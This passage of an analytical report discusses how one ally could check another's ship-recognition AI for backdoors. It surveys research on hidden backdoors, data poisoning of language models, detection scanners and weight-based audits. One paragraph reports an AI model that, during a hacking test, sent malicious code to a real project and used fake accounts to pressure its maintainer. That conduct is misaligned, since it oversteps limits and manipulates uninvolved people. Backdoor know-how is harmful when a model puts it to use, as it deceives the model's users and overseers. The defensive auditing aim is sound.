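The 2022 white-box result doesn't show that A could hide a backdoor in a modern ship-recognition model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tried the construction on a real architecture. Engineers normally go on to train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors would survive that, though they proved that the signature backdoor can survive any amount of the usual further training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a more serious criticism of the lattice version. They point out that someone without the secret can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does, so the backdoor's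 owner would gain no special power over the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for networks with many layers. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, other layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers, such as pixel values. When the compression is strong, even a tester with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of telling the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets its owner make a large change to an input while the model's output hardly changes. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the model treated a boot and a heavily altered copy as more alike than two ordinary boots. That could help someone plant a false match, but it isn't a general way to make a model mistake a frigate for a tanker.

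B could rule out this backdoor by refusing any model with a fixed random first layer, or by helping to choose that layer's numbers. Another group's method would hide backdoors in neural networks in general, including language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. For now, the theory is a reason for B not to treat a clean search of the weights as final, but the search is still worth doing because most attackers will use cruder methods.

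### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without access to it by corrupting some of its training data. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the data corrupted, which made large models look safer because they train on more data and an attacker would have to corrupt more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

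The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

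Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. An image model might also need a different number of examples. Still, if 250 pictures were enough to poison a collection of ten million, an inspector who looked at 10,000 pictures chosen at random would have a 78 percent chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones (0.999^250). Even if the sample included a poisoned picture, the inspector would have to recognise it.

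Compared with A, a data poisoner does have one disadvantage. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples can't give a backdoor the protection of a secret key. The model had to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and as many examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could not install rules that were too hard for the defender to reconstruct.

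But B would need examples that set off the trigger, and might have none until something went wrong. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key, choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, all of which A can do to its own model.

### Searching the weights

Several recent methods look for backdoors without knowing the trigger, and the most successful need the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. It then tries pieces of recurring strings as triggers. A real trigger changes the model's answers and makes them more predictable, and the model processes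 it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where there is no single reply to look for.

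Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model. A statistic calculated from the weights identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. In eight models trained to resist it, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network but no longer ranked first overall.

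Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for a wider range of hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance in tests. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ sharply on prompts close to the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Its difference from the imitation was 204 standard deviations above normal on such prompts and about 4 on near misses. For a model triggered by an arbitrary code word, the figures were 15 and 6.

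The method can only identify prompts that the auditor thought to include, and Haselhorst and colleagues had added a few groups related to the triggers. An auditor who knew nothing about the triggers would need a very broad collection and some luck. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques and found that some could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, also describes detection as difficult and recommends several overlapping defences.

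B has two advantages over these auditors. First, a ship model chooses among only a few labels. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that older methods, which search for an input pattern that forces a particular answer, may work well on such classifiers. They struggle with language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The Microsoft scanner would not work here, because a ship model can't recite its training data. Second, B knows what it fears, such as an enemy frigate labelled "neutral". *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing detection methods, assumes that defenders usually know this much about the attacker's aim.

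### The case for more than query access

All these searches need more than the model's answers to B's queries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internals. If B's experts had the weights, they could calculate which changes to a picture would push the label towards "neutral" and use them to find a possible trigger, which they would have to guess if they could only query the model. They could also observe the network's internal activity, or retrain a copy and see whether any hidden behaviour resurfaced.

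*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum and is more positive about its value. Queries give direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, work on any design, and expose less of the owner's property. This is a strong argument for using queries to find ordinary faults, because B cares about the labels and not how the network arrives at them, but a weak argument for using them to find a hidden trigger.

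A would object that white-box access means handing over the weights. To avoid this, B could run its search program on the weights inside a secure enclave and receive only an agreed result. Some results would reveal little about A's model. For example, a list of B's own pictures that produced strange internal activity would mainly help B decide where to look next.

A suspected trigger is harder to release safely, because B's program could hide part of the weights in it. A grey pattern of 100 by 100 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 80,000 bits, 400 times as many as the 20 error rates that A might have agreed to release from an ordinary test. A and B might agree that the enclave would report only "pattern found" or "nothing found", and that engineers from both countries would examine any pattern together. Investigators also tend to work in rounds, using odd results from one test to choose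 the next, so A would have to approve new code repeatedly. The Gemini pilot tested only a model's answers, so it provides little evidence of how well a search of the weights would work. An enclave also can't help B find a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights.

### Who put it there

The evidence B should ask for depends on whether it is worried about A, about an outsider or about an honest mistake.

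| Source of the behaviour | Does A want to find it? | Most useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by A | No | Training that B can verify, with jointly chosen random numbers; B's own search of the weights | A's records and test results |
| Planted by a third party | Yes | Records of where data, software and labels came from; a search of the weights by either ally | Random tests of the finished model |
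| Unintended | Yes, though it may not want to tell B | Tests in B's waters; fault reports from the field | Supply-chain checks |

If A only sends labels to a shared map, it doesn't need a backdoor to deceive B, because it can send a false label. A backdoor becomes useful once B holds a sealed copy of the model, or once attestation ties each label to the tested version. A backdoor doesn't endanger A's own crews as long as only A knows the trigger, so their use of the same model shouldn't reassure B. Crypto AG's secret owners relied on a similar advantage. Records that A wrote itself can't rule out a backdoor, so B would need to verify the training or search the weights. Many allies will reasonably decide that they trust A enough to do neither.

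A's records are much more valuable when the threat comes from a third party, because A's interests then match B's. The records should show who collected and labelled each batch of pictures, who could alter the files, and whether the engineers started from a model they had downloaded. If a labelling contractor had employed a spy, A could recheck that contractor's pictures instead of all ten million. A could also give B a hash of the records when training ends, so that B could detect any later changes. The full records would reveal which ships A had been watching, so B might have to let an evaluator that both countries trust examine them instead.

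B's own tests help most with unintended behaviour, since nobody has designed the fault to evade them. Such faults can include harmful actions as well as labelling errors. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took action against real people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. For systems that act on their own, B therefore needs logs of their actions as well as test scores. Enemies can also exploit a mistake that nobody planted. If the model happens to ignore small boats beside large ones, an enemy who discovers this can use it just like a planted trigger.

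B may find strange behaviour without being able to tell where it came from. Microsoft warns that both innocent failures in a model's development and malicious changes can produce what looks like a backdoor. Suppose the model marks every ferry with a red funnel as hostile. A might have caused this deliberately, an enemy agent might have mislabelled some pictures, or perhaps the only red funnels in the training data belonged to a hostile navy's supply ships. The training records could show that the labels were correct but the pictures were unrepresentative, which would point to an honest mistake. Without those records, B would have to decide whether to accuse its ally of sabotage with only the model's errors as evidence.
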